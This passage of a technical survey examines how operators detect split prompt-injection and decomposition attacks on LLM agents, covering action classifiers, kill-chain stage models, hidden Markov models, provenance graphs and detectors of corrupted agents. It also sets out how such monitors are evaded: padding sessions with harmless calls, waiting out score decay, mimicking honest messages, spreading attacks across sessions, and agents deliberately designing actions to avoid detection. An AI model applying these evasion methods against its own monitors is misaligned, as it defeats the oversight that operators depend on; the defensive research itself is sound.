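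Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent was about to stop anyway and each flag takes reviewers' time away from other cases. That makes sense if the monitor's job is to prevent harmful actions. But an operator looking for attackers would want to know that the user was attempting an attack, especially if the user might take the remaining requests to another account. A log entry for later review would be enough for that purpose.

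### A monitor in everyday use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in a working product. A classifier decides whether the agent's riskier tool calls may run, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and judges whether the user authorised the action. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate filter scans those results and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds a likely injection.

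Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other views of the transcript. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Showing it only the tool calls gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

A fast first check blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Calls that fail this check go to a slower one that reasons before deciding. Together, the two checks blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

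These error rates are per call and the Oxford figures are per trace, so they aren't comparable. A long session has many calls, so even a 0.4% rate can produce wrongful blocks. The agent therefore gets the reason for each block and can try a safer approach. Anthropic has since made this mode the default on several plans. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

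When an orchestrator hands a task to a sub-agent, its brief takes the place of the user's message, so everything in the brief looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier before the handoff, while the brief is still recognisable as the orchestrator's own choice, and the classifier can refuse the handoff. The classifier also reviews the sub-agent's full list of actions before its results go back, in case an injection took over partway through. If it flags a problem at that point, it only adds a warning to the results.

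In the staff mailing, the first of these checks could compare the request for every employee's address with what the user had asked for. This check offers less protection against decomposition attacks, because the classifier treats the user as the source of authority. Anthropic reported no test on such attacks.

### Limits of the evidence

Gemma wrote all the agent's replies and tool results in the decomposition traces, and the researchers had told it the attacker's goal. This might have left clues that real traces wouldn't contain. To check, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 attacks without telling Gemma the goal. The content monitor's AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. This suggests that telling Gemma the goal did little to help the monitor, but realistic tool results could still change the scores.

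The timing results also depend on labels from a language model. Claude Opus 5 chose the first harmful commitment in each decomposition attack. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 traces, and the timing results exclude those 105. A model from another company relabelled 40 traces and chose the same message as Claude Opus 5 in 27 of them. Most of their disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all.

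The attackers in the benchmark don't adapt to the monitor. In a small experiment, Gemma rewrote the text of traces that a monitor had caught, leaving the agent's tool calls unchanged, and got past the action monitor in at most 2 of 40 traces. A live attacker could also change the actions. Pramod and colleagues point to SLEIGHT-Bench, in which the agent is the adversary and designs its actions to avoid detection. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6, with a 1% false-positive rate, missed 20 of that benchmark's 40 attacks in all ten trials.

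Long sessions are another problem for monitors that read everything. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied the length of agent traces from 2 to 64 turns. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results didn't predict this. Operators should therefore test their chosen model on sessions as long as the ones it will monitor in practice. Attackers may be able to exploit length. Kothamasu and colleagues found that attack success didn't consistently fall as the number of subtasks grew, although their comparison couldn't isolate the effect of length.

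Every trace in the Oxford benchmark has a single central agent. Pramod and colleagues describe an extension of the method to several agents but haven't tested the extension. In it, each sub-agent has its own trace and its own harm window, and the orchestrator takes the user's role. If an orchestrator gives each piece of an attack to a different sub-agent, a monitor that reads one sub-agent's trace reads only one piece of the attack, which is the same problem a filter has when it reads one request.

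They suggest watching the orchestrator's trace, because it contains every brief. In the staff mailing, the planning agent's trace would hold the outside email, the request for addresses and the order to send the messages. An operator that controls all the agents could also merge their traces chronologically and monitor the result. Neither approach helps if the attacker coordinates separate sessions from outside. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor reading one context at a time caught nearly all decomposition attacks within a single context, but only about 20% of attacks spread over separate ones.

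## Matching tool calls to the stages of an attack

A sequential monitor relies on a language model to judge what looks suspicious. An older approach, from network intrusion detection, starts with a description of how attacks usually unfold. The defender sorts events into stages, such as getting in, collecting data and sending it out, and raises an alarm when the events progress as they would in an attack. This could help detect split attacks because a database lookup that looks harmless by itself can still match one stage of a sequence that looks harmful.

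### Kill chains

The best-known list of stages comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin, whose response team had studied intrusions between 2004 and 2010. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, divides an intrusion into reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The paper borrows the military term *kill chain* because the attacker has to get through every stage, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. A defender who identifies the current stage also knows that the earlier ones have succeeded. For example, if an attacker's program is installed on a machine, delivery and exploitation have already succeeded.

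Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, adapt the idea to attacks that begin with a prompt injection:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to ignore its safety training or standing instructions |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for useful tools and data on the attacker's behalf |
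| Persistence | The instructions remain in the agent's memory, or in documents it will read again |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs |
| Actions on objective | The agent steals data, moves money or does other harm |

An analysis of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 reports that at least 21 crossed four or more stages, although its own table adds up to 22. None crossed more than five. Morris II, a demonstration of a self-copying email, reached five. The email injected instructions into an email assistant, got past the model's restrictions through role-play, stayed in the mailbox for later retrieval, stole data and copied itself into outgoing mail.

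Brodt and colleagues chose the 36 cases for their prominence, and many are researchers' demonstrations, so the count isn't an estimate of how many real attacks have four stages. It also doesn't show how many separate events a defender could observe. One email can carry both the injected instructions and the text that overrides the model's restrictions, so a single call to read mail can complete two stages of the attack.

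Brodt and colleagues also warn that attackers may skip, merge or overlap stages. A detector that requires every stage in order would miss many attacks, so detectors need a way to weigh incomplete evidence.

### A hidden Markov model with three stages

A *hidden Markov model* estimates which stage a session has reached from the calls the defender observes. The stages are "hidden" because no log records them. The model's *transition probabilities* are the chances of moving from one stage to another between calls, and its *emission probabilities* are the chances of observing each kind of call in a given stage. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next stage depends only on the current one.

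Here is a small model of the staff mailing, with three stages and invented, purely illustrative numbers:

| Current stage | Next: ordinary | Next: collecting | Next: sending | Call: read mail | Call: look up addresses | Call: send message |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary work | 95% | 5% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Collecting data | 0% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Sending to victims | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

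Suppose a session has a 98% chance of starting in ordinary work and a 1% chance of starting in each attack stage. The agents read an email, look up addresses twice and send a message.

The model keeps a weight for each stage. After the first call, each weight is the starting chance times the emission probability, which gives 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588 for ordinary work and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 for each attack stage. For each later call, the new weight of stage j is

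The new weight of stage j is (the sum over all stages i of the old weight of i × the chance of moving from i to j) × the chance of the observed call in j.

For the first lookup, the weight of collecting is (0.588 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.024. The same calculation gives 0.0559 for ordinary work and 0.0001 for sending. The probability of an attack is the two attack weights divided by the total, or about 30%. Continuing in this way gives:

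| Call | Probability of attack, call judged alone | Probability of attack, with the earlier calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Read mail | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Look up addresses | 8.4% | 30% |
| Look up addresses | 8.4% | 74% |
| Send message | 3.0% | 80% |

No call exceeds 8.4% alone, but the four calls in sequence reach 80%. In reverse order they reach only 34%, because sending a message before looking anyone up fits the attack less well.

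The 80% figure depends heavily on the assumed rate of attacks. If the two 1% starting chances and the 5% chance of moving from ordinary work to collecting were each a hundred times smaller, the final figure would be about 3%.

In practice, the probabilities should come from training data. *A Systematic Survey on Multi-step Attack Detection* (Navarro, Deruyver and Parrend, 2018) reports that several earlier detectors used hidden Markov models to describe known attacks without explaining how, or whether, the models had been fitted to data. *Real-Time Multistep Attack Prediction Based on Hidden Markov Models* (Holgado, Villagra and Vazquez, 2020) does better because, according to the survey, its method estimates a separate model for each type of attack from past alerts.

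Those alerts gave the older detectors a considerable advantage. An alert means another security system has already found something suspicious, whereas most tool calls are part of an agent's normal work.

### ChainWatch

ChainWatch, which Narayan and colleagues published in July 2026, adapts Holgado and colleagues' method to MCP tool calls. It is a design: nobody has built it or measured its performance. Narayan and colleagues haven't yet estimated the transition probabilities either. (*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists ChainWatch among learned monitors, which makes it sound further along than it is.)

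ChainWatch divides an attack into six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration. In the first two, the attacker tries out the available tools and then behaves normally for a while before injecting anything.

The design converts each call into 20 numbers. Five give the type of call (read, write, execute, network or configure) and one scores the sensitivity of its arguments. Four describe the flow of data, such as whether the call reuses an earlier result, and three describe timing. The other seven mark warning signs in the tool's output, including text that looks like an instruction and a tool definition that has changed. A hidden Markov model uses these numbers to assign a stage to each call, and five rules then check the last ten calls:

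| Rule | Pattern | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Reconnaissance, then immediate access to sensitive data | Warning |
| R2 | Sensitive data in a session that uses two or more servers | Warning |
| R3 | A late-stage read, then a network call carrying the data within five steps | Critical |
| R4 | A jump of two or more stages | Warning |
| R5 | A configuration change at stage 4 or later | Critical |

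A critical alert blocks the pending call, while a warning asks a person to review it. Narayan and colleagues chose a window of ten calls because they estimate that documented attacks take four to seven calls.

They traced five attack scenarios through the design by hand, choosing the feature values themselves, and report a critical alert in every one. They included no honest sessions, so the exercise provides no evidence about false alarms.

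### Checking the scenarios

The first scenario illustrates the kind of chain that Li and colleagues studied in STAC. An attacker uses a banking agent to check the balance, list the payees, add a new payee and transfer money. ChainWatch would label these calls as stages 1, 2, 4 and 6. R4 would fire when the attacker adds the payee, and R3 would supposedly block the transfer.

Anyone paying a new plumber might make the same four calls. The features don't record whether the account holder wanted to pay the recipient, so the rules can't tell a legitimate payment from an attack without an intent specification or some other record of what the user authorised.

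R3 also may not fire. As Narayan and colleagues word it, the rule requires a read at a late stage, but the two reads in this scenario are at stages 1 and 2, and adding a payee is a write. If it doesn't fire, the fraud raises only the warning from R4, and the transfer isn't blocked.

The third scenario has a plainer inconsistency. A malicious server changes a tool's definition after the user has approved it, then redirects the user's WhatsApp messages. Narayan and colleagues report a critical alert, but the only rule they say would fire is R4, which issues warnings. Under their rules, the redirection would go ahead while a person reviewed the warning. R5 could block the redirection if ChainWatch classed it as a configuration change, but they don't mention that.

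The second scenario fits the rules better. A planted GitHub issue leads a coding agent to read a private file and publish its contents in a pull request (a proposed code change). This is a late-stage read followed by a network call carrying the data, as R3 requires. The design also has a feature for the planted instruction.

A more general problem is that all six of ChainWatch's hidden stages belong to an attack. The worked example has an "ordinary work" stage that can account for innocent calls. ChainWatch has no such stage, so it has to give an honest agent's calls an attack label, probably "trust building", whose listed signs are harmless patterns and low sensitivity. If the agent then makes one sensitive change, its label could jump from stage 2 to stage 4 and trigger R4. Adding a stage for ordinary work would be an obvious improvement.

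R1 may also cause false alarms. One sign of reconnaissance is a request for the list of available tools, but MCP clients normally make that request so that the model can use the tools. A legitimate session that lists its tools and then opens a confidential file could match the rule. Narayan and colleagues expect R2 to cause false alarms in companies whose ordinary work spans several services.

### Measurements from related detectors

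*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tests a simpler method related to ChainWatch on agents that leaked data or broke other safety limits without being attacked. The method's stages are risk levels, which it calculates using rules based on the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It then uses a Markov chain, fitted to past traces for each kind of task, to estimate the chance that the agent will soon violate a safety limit.

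On 72 test traces, this monitor detected 94.7% of violations with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6%, with a false-positive rate of 38.2%. Giving the language model the three most recent actions raised its detection rate to 57.9% and its false-positive rate to 47.1%.

However, the kind of task might explain nearly all of the monitor's success. Of the 357 traces, all 100 research and communication traces ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling traces, but only 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging traces did. Flagging every research, communication and data-handling trace and no others would catch 97% of the violations with a false-positive rate of 12%, about the same as the monitor achieved. A fairer test would need safe and unsafe traces of the same kind of task.

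The labels are also rough. The classifier detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed the sensitive parts first, so some of the "violations" may have been harmless.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) reports that one type of detector had an AUC of 0.64 when it received the tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments. With numerical summaries of the text in the arguments and responses, its AUC was 0.92. This suggests that ChainWatch's features for the type and timing of calls may contribute less than those that depend on content.

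Zavrak's best detector, with an AUC of 0.975, combined the text summaries from a whole session and ignored the order of the calls. Order could still help detect split attacks, because the attacks in this dataset tampered with a tool's inputs or outputs, which often left evidence in the text that a detector could find without knowing the order. When the attacker changed only an input, such as a file path, one detector caught just 37% of attacks.

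A stage model should also be tested on tasks it wasn't trained on. In Zavrak's experiments, the detector without text had an AUC of 0.64 when training and test sessions came from different tasks, but 0.90 when they could come from the same tasks. It had apparently learned which tools went with which task, which wouldn't help on new tasks.

### Attacks that outlast the window

An attacker can avoid R3 by having the agent make enough harmless calls between reading the data and sending it that the read drops out of the ten-call window. Navarro and colleagues note that network attackers may leave hours, days or months between stages and add irrelevant actions to confuse the defender.

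Slow attacks work on commercial coding agents too. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tested staged prompt injections on long runs of Claude Code and Codex. Hundreds of the injections worked in several steps, passing through files, memory or work delegated to sub-agents before the agent took the harmful action. The agent still completed its real task in these cases. The number of attempts varied, so the counts aren't success rates.

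A hidden Markov model does not need a fixed window, since its weights carry forward evidence from all earlier calls. But harmless calls can dilute that evidence. In the worked example, if the agents read three harmless emails between the second lookup and the message, the final probability of an attack is 7% instead of 80%, because each email counts as evidence of ordinary work.

Shawly, Elghariani and colleagues (2018), in *Architectures for Detecting Interleaved Multi-stage Network Attacks Using Hidden Markov Models*, studied a related problem, in which alerts from several network attacks arrive mixed together. In one of their designs, an unrelated alert sends the model back to its first stage. The other is meant to separate the alerts by attack before any model processes them. Trace identifiers could do some of this sorting for agents' tool calls, but they wouldn't remove harmless calls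 that the attacker deliberately put in the same job.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, by contrast, never lowers its record of data exposure once an agent has read a password, even if the agent pads the session with harmless calls. But honest agents accumulate risk too. In the paper's model, every session eventually reaches a violation if it runs long enough, so an agent that works for days could trigger an alarm just by doing a lot of work.

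### Stages in different agents' windows

If each agent has its own window, R3 can't connect the lookup in the staff mailing to the outgoing messages, because no window contains both.

The company could instead keep one window per trace identifier for all three agents' calls. Ten calls might then cover only three or four steps by each agent, so the window would have to be longer.

A shared window still doesn't help if the attack continues in a new session. In one of Azarafrooz's test scenarios, the attack is split across sessions 5, 11 and 17 of 23. The first two pieces belong to initial access and the third to lateral movement. Even a detector that had all three pieces and labelled them correctly would detect only one change of stage.

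## Following data and commands through a graph of agents

A stage model reads events in order, so it can lose track of an attack when harmless calls come between the steps. A *provenance graph* instead connects events that touched the same thing. If one agent writes a file on Monday and another reads it on Thursday, the file links the two events no matter how much happened in between. Investigators already use such graphs to trace intrusions through operating systems, and AScope extends them to agents.

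### The staff mailing as a graph

The nodes of an ordinary provenance graph are processes (running programs), files and network addresses. Each edge records that one node acted on another at a certain time. AScope adds the agents themselves as nodes. Cai and colleagues write each event as

e = (l, s, r, o, t),

where l is the layer the event comes from (the agents' software or the operating system), s is the subject that acted, r is the type of action, o is the object it acted on, and t is the time.

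In the staff mailing, the main events might be as follows (the times are invented, and the table leaves out the events in which agents start programs):

| Event | Time | Subject | Action | Object |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01 | Inbox program | Receives an email from | Outside address |
| 2 | 10:02 | Planning agent | Requests addresses from | Data agent |
| 3 | 10:02 | Database program | Reads | Staff file |
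| 4 | 10:03 | Data agent | Returns addresses to | Planning agent |
| 5 | 10:03 | Planning agent | Passes addresses to | Third agent |
| 6 | 10:04 | Sending program | Sends messages to | Gmail's servers |

A defender can trace the outgoing messages backwards through the graph. The third agent got its list of recipients from the planning agent, which got it from the data agent. The data agent's database program had read the staff file. Another branch leads from the planning agent back to the outside email. At each node, the defender follows only earlier events, since an email that arrived at 10:05 can't have caused a lookup at 10:02.

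The branch to the email is the weaker evidence because the walk reaches every email the planning agent had read before it asked for the addresses. The addresses are easier to follow because the same text appears in the database result, the brief and the outgoing messages. AGATE's source records rely on similar matches.

A graph is especially useful when agents influence each other through files. *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, in which Wei, Shen and colleagues presented the first version of AScope (then called MAScope), gives an example. A web agent downloads a configuration document, a code agent uses it to update a script, and an executor agent runs the script. The updated script contains an attacker's addition that reads a private login key and sends it to an outside server. The agents' own logs might show only a routine update and a routine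 run, but the graph links the download to the stolen key through the script.

### How AScope scores a path

AScope joins the agents' logs to the operating system's events, then has a language model pick out sensitive items from the messages, tool inputs and outputs. The model works from a fixed list of categories covering personal details, credentials, system details, code and financial records. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, adding this list raised precision from 42.6% to 72.5% but lowered recall from 72.1% to 54.4%, so the model missed almost half of the sensitive items.

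Each item gets a sensitivity score. This starts from a base value for its category, such as 0.96 for a password, 0.93 for a key or 0.68 for contact details, and rises if the surrounding text contains warning signs such as an outside destination. The researchers set the base values by rating sample records by hand and averaging the ratings. The weight of an event is then

w(e) = (sum of the sensitivities of its items) × α × (1 + β·u),

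where α depends on the type of action, u is 1 if the destination is untrusted and 0 otherwise, and β sets how much an untrusted destination matters. The researchers' values of α are 0.31 for calls between agents, 0.57 for starting or ending a process, 0.79 for reading or writing a file and 0.78 for network traffic.

AScope adds up the weights along a path, but older events count for less. If the path has events e₁, …, eₘ at times t₁, …, tₘ, its score is

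Score = Σ γ^(tₘ − tᵢ) · w(eᵢ),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast events fade. AScope passes the highest-scoring paths to another language model, the *supervisor*, which decides whether they are attacks.

Here is the calculation for the staff mailing, with invented values of γ = 0.9 per minute and β = 0.5. The list of addresses and the sender's address in the original email each count as one item of contact details. Gmail is a trusted destination.

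| Event | Weight | Minutes before the end | Decay factor | Contribution |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.796 | 3 | 0.729 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.810 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.537 | 2 | 0.810 | 0.435 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.190 |
| 6 | 0.530 | 0 | 1 | 0.530 |
| **Total** | | | | **1.925** |

Event 2 is the order that started the theft, but its weight is zero because the brief contains only a request for addresses, not any actual addresses. An event also gets a weight of zero if the extraction model misses its only sensitive item, so the model's low recall directly affects the ranking.

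Because the score sums over items, it could also rank an ordinary company newsletter above a stolen password. If the extraction model lists 200 staff addresses separately, sending them adds 200 × 0.68 × 0.78, or about 106, to the score, while sending one password to an untrusted server adds about 1.1. The operator can prevent this by capping the sum or counting similar items together.

### What decay costs

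Decay keeps a busy agent's old activity from piling up until every path looks dangerous, but it also helps an attacker who can wait. At γ = 0.9 per minute, an event that is an hour old keeps 0.9⁶⁰ of its weight, or about 0.2%.

If the third agent sends the messages at 11:04 instead of 10:04, the five earlier events contribute less than 0.003 in total, and the score drops from 1.925 to 0.533. This is almost exactly what the mailing would score with no history. The graph still contains the whole path from the email to the messages, but it may rank too low to reach the supervisor.

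A slower decay delays this problem. With γ = 0.9995 per minute, an event keeps about 49% of its weight after a day but less than 1% after a week. With γ = 1, nothing fades, and long paths get high scores just because they contain many events. An operator could instead exempt certain events from decay, such as reading the staff database or receiving content from a stranger, although Cai and colleagues didn't test this.

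### Intent, data flow and privilege

The supervisor compares the actions in each path it receives with the session's intent specification. It also checks whether sensitive data is going to an untrusted destination and whether agents or programs are gaining powers they shouldn't have. It returns a yes or no, with a short explanation that cites evidence such as a file path or a destination.

The data-flow check treats an item as sensitive if its score is at least 0.7. Contact details start at 0.68, so the staff addresses fall just short unless a warning sign raises their score. If the company trusts Gmail, there may be no such sign, and the check would allow the mailing. On the researchers' validation data, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut recall from 100% to 42%.

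For the privilege check, a language model estimates how much power each node has, and a step from a less powerful node to a more powerful one can count as a violation. This suits one of the researchers' scenarios, in which an instruction planted in a résumé leads an assistant agent to start a command shell and send out a user's password. In the staff mailing, the planning agent's call to the data agent may also be a step up in power, but the company set up the agents to work that way. MAScope had a different check here, for whether each agent kept to its role, as all three agents in the staff mailing do.

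That leaves the intent check, which can catch the mailing if the specification predates the malicious email and doesn't allow mailing the staff. Like other intent checks, it is much less useful when the user is the attacker.

### Results on ten scenarios

Cai and colleagues built ten attack scenarios across five applications, each with about 2,000 log entries from the agents and the operating system. People marked the nodes and paths that belonged to each attack. AScope found 55 of the 72 malicious nodes and wrongly flagged two others, for an F1 of 85.3%. It recovered only 13 of the 23 complete paths and reported three false ones, for an F1 of 66.7%. (The counts for individual scenarios add up to four false paths, which would make it 65.0%.)

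AScope recovered at least one path in every scenario, but it recovered all the paths in only one scenario. That would be enough to raise an alarm, but an investigator relying on the output would often have an incomplete account of the attack. Strict scoring accounts for some of the shortfall. When several paths meet at the same node, AScope may merge them into one, which then doesn't match the separate paths that people had marked.

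Every scenario contained an attack, so the results don't show how often AScope would flag a harmless job. AScope took between 52 and 197 seconds to process a scenario, depending on the language model. Building the graph took about 0.02 seconds of that, and extracting sensitive items took most of the rest. At that speed, AScope might not finish analyzing the staff mailing until after the messages had gone out.

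The researchers also removed parts of AScope to measure their effect on finding malicious nodes:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 96.5% | 76.4% | 85.3% |
| Without the supervisor's path analysis | 90.9% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| Without extraction of sensitive items | 55.9% | 70.9% | 62.0% |
| Without the graph | 23.1% | 20.8% | 21.9% |

The graph makes by far the largest difference. In the version without it, a language model applied the same policies directly to the raw logs. But the graph both connects related events and means the model doesn't have to read 2,000 entries. Testing a version that gives the model a short selection of events without connecting them would help separate these effects.

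### The same detector without system events

The researchers also compared AScope with AlignmentCheck on 645 AgentDojo traces, which contain no operating-system events. AlignmentCheck is Meta's tool for checking an agent's trace against the user's objective. Both tools received the same evidence and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The researchers counted a trace as an attack only if the attacker achieved their goal, which happened in 288 traces.

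Both tools flagged 284 of the 288, a recall of 98.6%. AlignmentCheck raised 35 false alarms on the other 357 traces (9.8%), while AScope raised 81 (22.7%). The tools disagreed on 46 traces, and AScope was wrong about all of them. The gap was widest on Slack tasks, where AScope flagged 18 of the 29 traces in which the attack had failed and AlignmentCheck flagged two.

All the harmless traces here contain a planted instruction that didn't achieve its goal. AScope apparently often treated exposure to the instruction as an attack, the same mistake Pramod and colleagues found in monitors that judge content instead of actions. The 22.7% therefore isn't an estimate of the false-alarm rate on ordinary office work.

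Together, the two experiments suggest that AScope's advantage comes from linking the agents' actions to what happened on the computer. Its policies and judging model gave it no advantage on AgentDojo, where there were no system events to link. On the ten scenarios, the same policies worked badly on raw logs. An operator who has only the agents' messages and tool calls would probably do better with AlignmentCheck, which is simpler.

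This conclusion is tentative because the experiments differ in other ways. AgentDojo has a single agent, and the researchers scored its whole traces instead of nodes. A more direct test would be to remove the system events from the ten scenarios and run both AScope and AlignmentCheck on them.

### Finding a bad agent from its messages

Other detectors use a graph that contains only agents and the messages between them, and look for an agent that an attacker has corrupted.

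*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on teams of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. G-Safeguard converts each agent's messages into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A *graph neural network* then adjusts each agent's embedding using those of the agents that write to it, and estimates the probability that an attacker has corrupted the agent. The researchers trained the network on conversations with known attackers. After each round, G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of any agent it classifies as corrupted.

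In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents connected in a chain answered common-sense questions, and 29.1% of them gave wrong or malicious answers at the start. After three rounds of discussion, the share was 45.9% without G-Safeguard and 27.5% with it. A detector trained on teams of eight also worked on much larger teams, reducing the share from 50.8% to 11.5% in a team of 65. G-Safeguard did worse on some attacks through tools. In a star-shaped team of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, the share was 25.0% with G-Safeguard and 16.7% without it.

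*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) gives each agent a separate node for each round and trains a network, without labelled attackers, to compress the graph and then rebuild it. The network rebuilds typical messages and links well and unusual ones badly, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest error before the next round.

GUARDIAN's detection rate ranged from 66.9% to 94.7% across datasets and types of error, under a measure that gives more credit for early detection. Most tests used four agents debating questions with known answers. When the researchers corrupted one GPT-4o agent in a debate about mathematics problems, the agents answered 72.1% correctly with GUARDIAN and 45.2% without a defence. But DyLAN, an ordinary framework that chooses which agents take part, reached 70.3%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from dropping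 weak contributors.

Some malicious agents are harder to recognise. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, planted agents that pushed inferior solutions, shifted the team to a different question, presented false information as common knowledge, or wasted time with needless detail. In teams without a coordinator, the false information cut success on programming tasks from 84% to 55%. The agents that wasted time barely affected accuracy but made discussions much longer.

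To find these agents, Xie and colleagues built AgentXposed. It uses a language model to rate each agent on six traits from personality psychology, based on the agent's messages. The model also watches for changes and asks follow-up questions modelled on a police interrogation technique. AgentXposed's F1 was between 65% and 81% on the covert agents, depending on their behaviour and how the team was organised. Agents that lied openly or had an overtly malicious personality were easier to detect, with an F1 above 89% in teams with a coordinator. The detection tests used conversations that included a planted agent, so they don't show how often AgentXposed would wrongly flag a member of an honest team.

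### Results when the attacker blends in

The tests of G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN were relatively easy because the attackers' messages differed noticeably from everyone else's. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, show why this matters. Suppose a detector accepts any message that scores at least zero, and honest messages all score at least m. If the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between embeddings, then a message at distance d from an honest one scores at least

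m − L·d.

The detector therefore accepts every message within a distance m/L of an honest one. Training on blatant attackers can make m large, which lets subtle attackers deviate further without being detected.

In experiments with agents running Llama 3.1, attackers whose messages resembled honest ones cut a team's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 65.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy under attack was 39.3% with G-Safeguard and 32.6% with GUARDIAN, so neither defence helped much. On school mathematics problems with Qwen3 agents, however, both defences recovered most of the lost accuracy.

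The timing of messages matters too. G-Safeguard expects agents to speak in rounds, but many real agents start work whenever a task arrives. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, tested both arrangements with stealthy attacks. They included BlindGuard, a relative of G-Safeguard that needs no labelled attackers, and their own detector, AcMAS:

| Detector | F1, in rounds | False positives, in rounds | F1, no rounds | False positives, no rounds |
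|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| G-Safeguard | 0.69–0.74 | 20–26% | 0.41–0.46 | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 0.54–0.58 | 30–35% | 0.31–0.35 | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 0.93–0.95 | 4–6% | 0.92–0.94 | 5–7% |

AcMAS reads a model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it produces an answer, and measures how far they are from the average in normal runs. It judges each agent separately, so it doesn't depend on rounds. But it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models used over the internet. Xu and colleagues also leave open how well it would withstand an attacker who shifts the activations gradually.

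Isolating suspect agents can also keep a team from finishing its tasks. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, five specialised agents together answered questions that required several documents. When G-Safeguard isolated suspects, the share of tasks the team finished fell from 96% to 68%. *SAIGuard* (2026) adds that a detector which waits for an agent's output may act only after the damage is done.

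### A chain of honest agents

In the staff mailing, the data agent and the third agent do nothing wrong, so a detector that labels agents correctly will label both honest. The planning agent follows the attacker's instruction, but its request for addresses can match an ordinary request word for word. In Zhang, Zheng and Chen's terms, the distance d is then zero, and any detector that accepts the ordinary request based on its embedding must also accept this one. The sender of the outside email isn't a member of the team, so the email isn't in the graph unless an agent quotes it.

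The team's normal behaviour isn't much use for comparison either. When four agents answer the same question, one that argues for a strange answer stands out, but the three agents in the staff mailing have different jobs, so their messages differ even on an ordinary day. If the detector did flag the planning agent, cutting its links would stop the mailing but also shut down the company's mail handling.

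AcMAS might do better here, because the planning agent's activations could change when it follows a planted instruction. But AcMAS would still have no basis for flagging the data agent or the third agent. In a decomposition attack, where every agent follows its own user's instructions, there may be no corrupted agent to find.

Some newer work puts less emphasis on finding the culprit. *PropGuard* (2026) argues that a defence should reconstruct how malicious influence spreads from agent to agent. *GRAD* (2026), which targets decomposition attacks, uses a graph of the steps in a job. It assesses each step's content and its possible relations to other steps before execution. Such a detector can flag a combination of steps even if every agent is honest, provided the steps are in the same graph.

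## Linking separate sessions, agents and accounts

Trace identifiers and provenance graphs can link the steps of an attack only if data passes from one step to the next inside the defender's systems. They can't link separate sessions when the attacker combines the answers outside those systems, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.

The defender has to choose which sessions to examine together and judge whether they amount to an attack. The choice is hard because there are so many combinations. A service with 1,000 sessions a day has 499,500 possible pairs, and an attack may span more than two sessions. A detector therefore needs a feature that links sessions, such as the user's account, the agent's tool calls, the writing style or the topic.

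### Reading one agent's sessions together

CSTM-Bench, which Azarafrooz released in April 2026, tests whether a detector can recognize an attack across sessions that have already been linked. Each attack scenario is a list of about 20 to 40 sessions with one agent, and the detector receives the whole list. The agent has a written policy, such as a support assistant's instruction to discuss orders but never share credentials.

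Each of the benchmark's two splits contains 26 attack scenarios, 14 easy harmless ones and 14 difficult harmless ones that resemble attacks. A difficult harmless scenario might be a long run of routine approvals that ends with one more request. An attack typically has about four harmful pieces among unrelated work.

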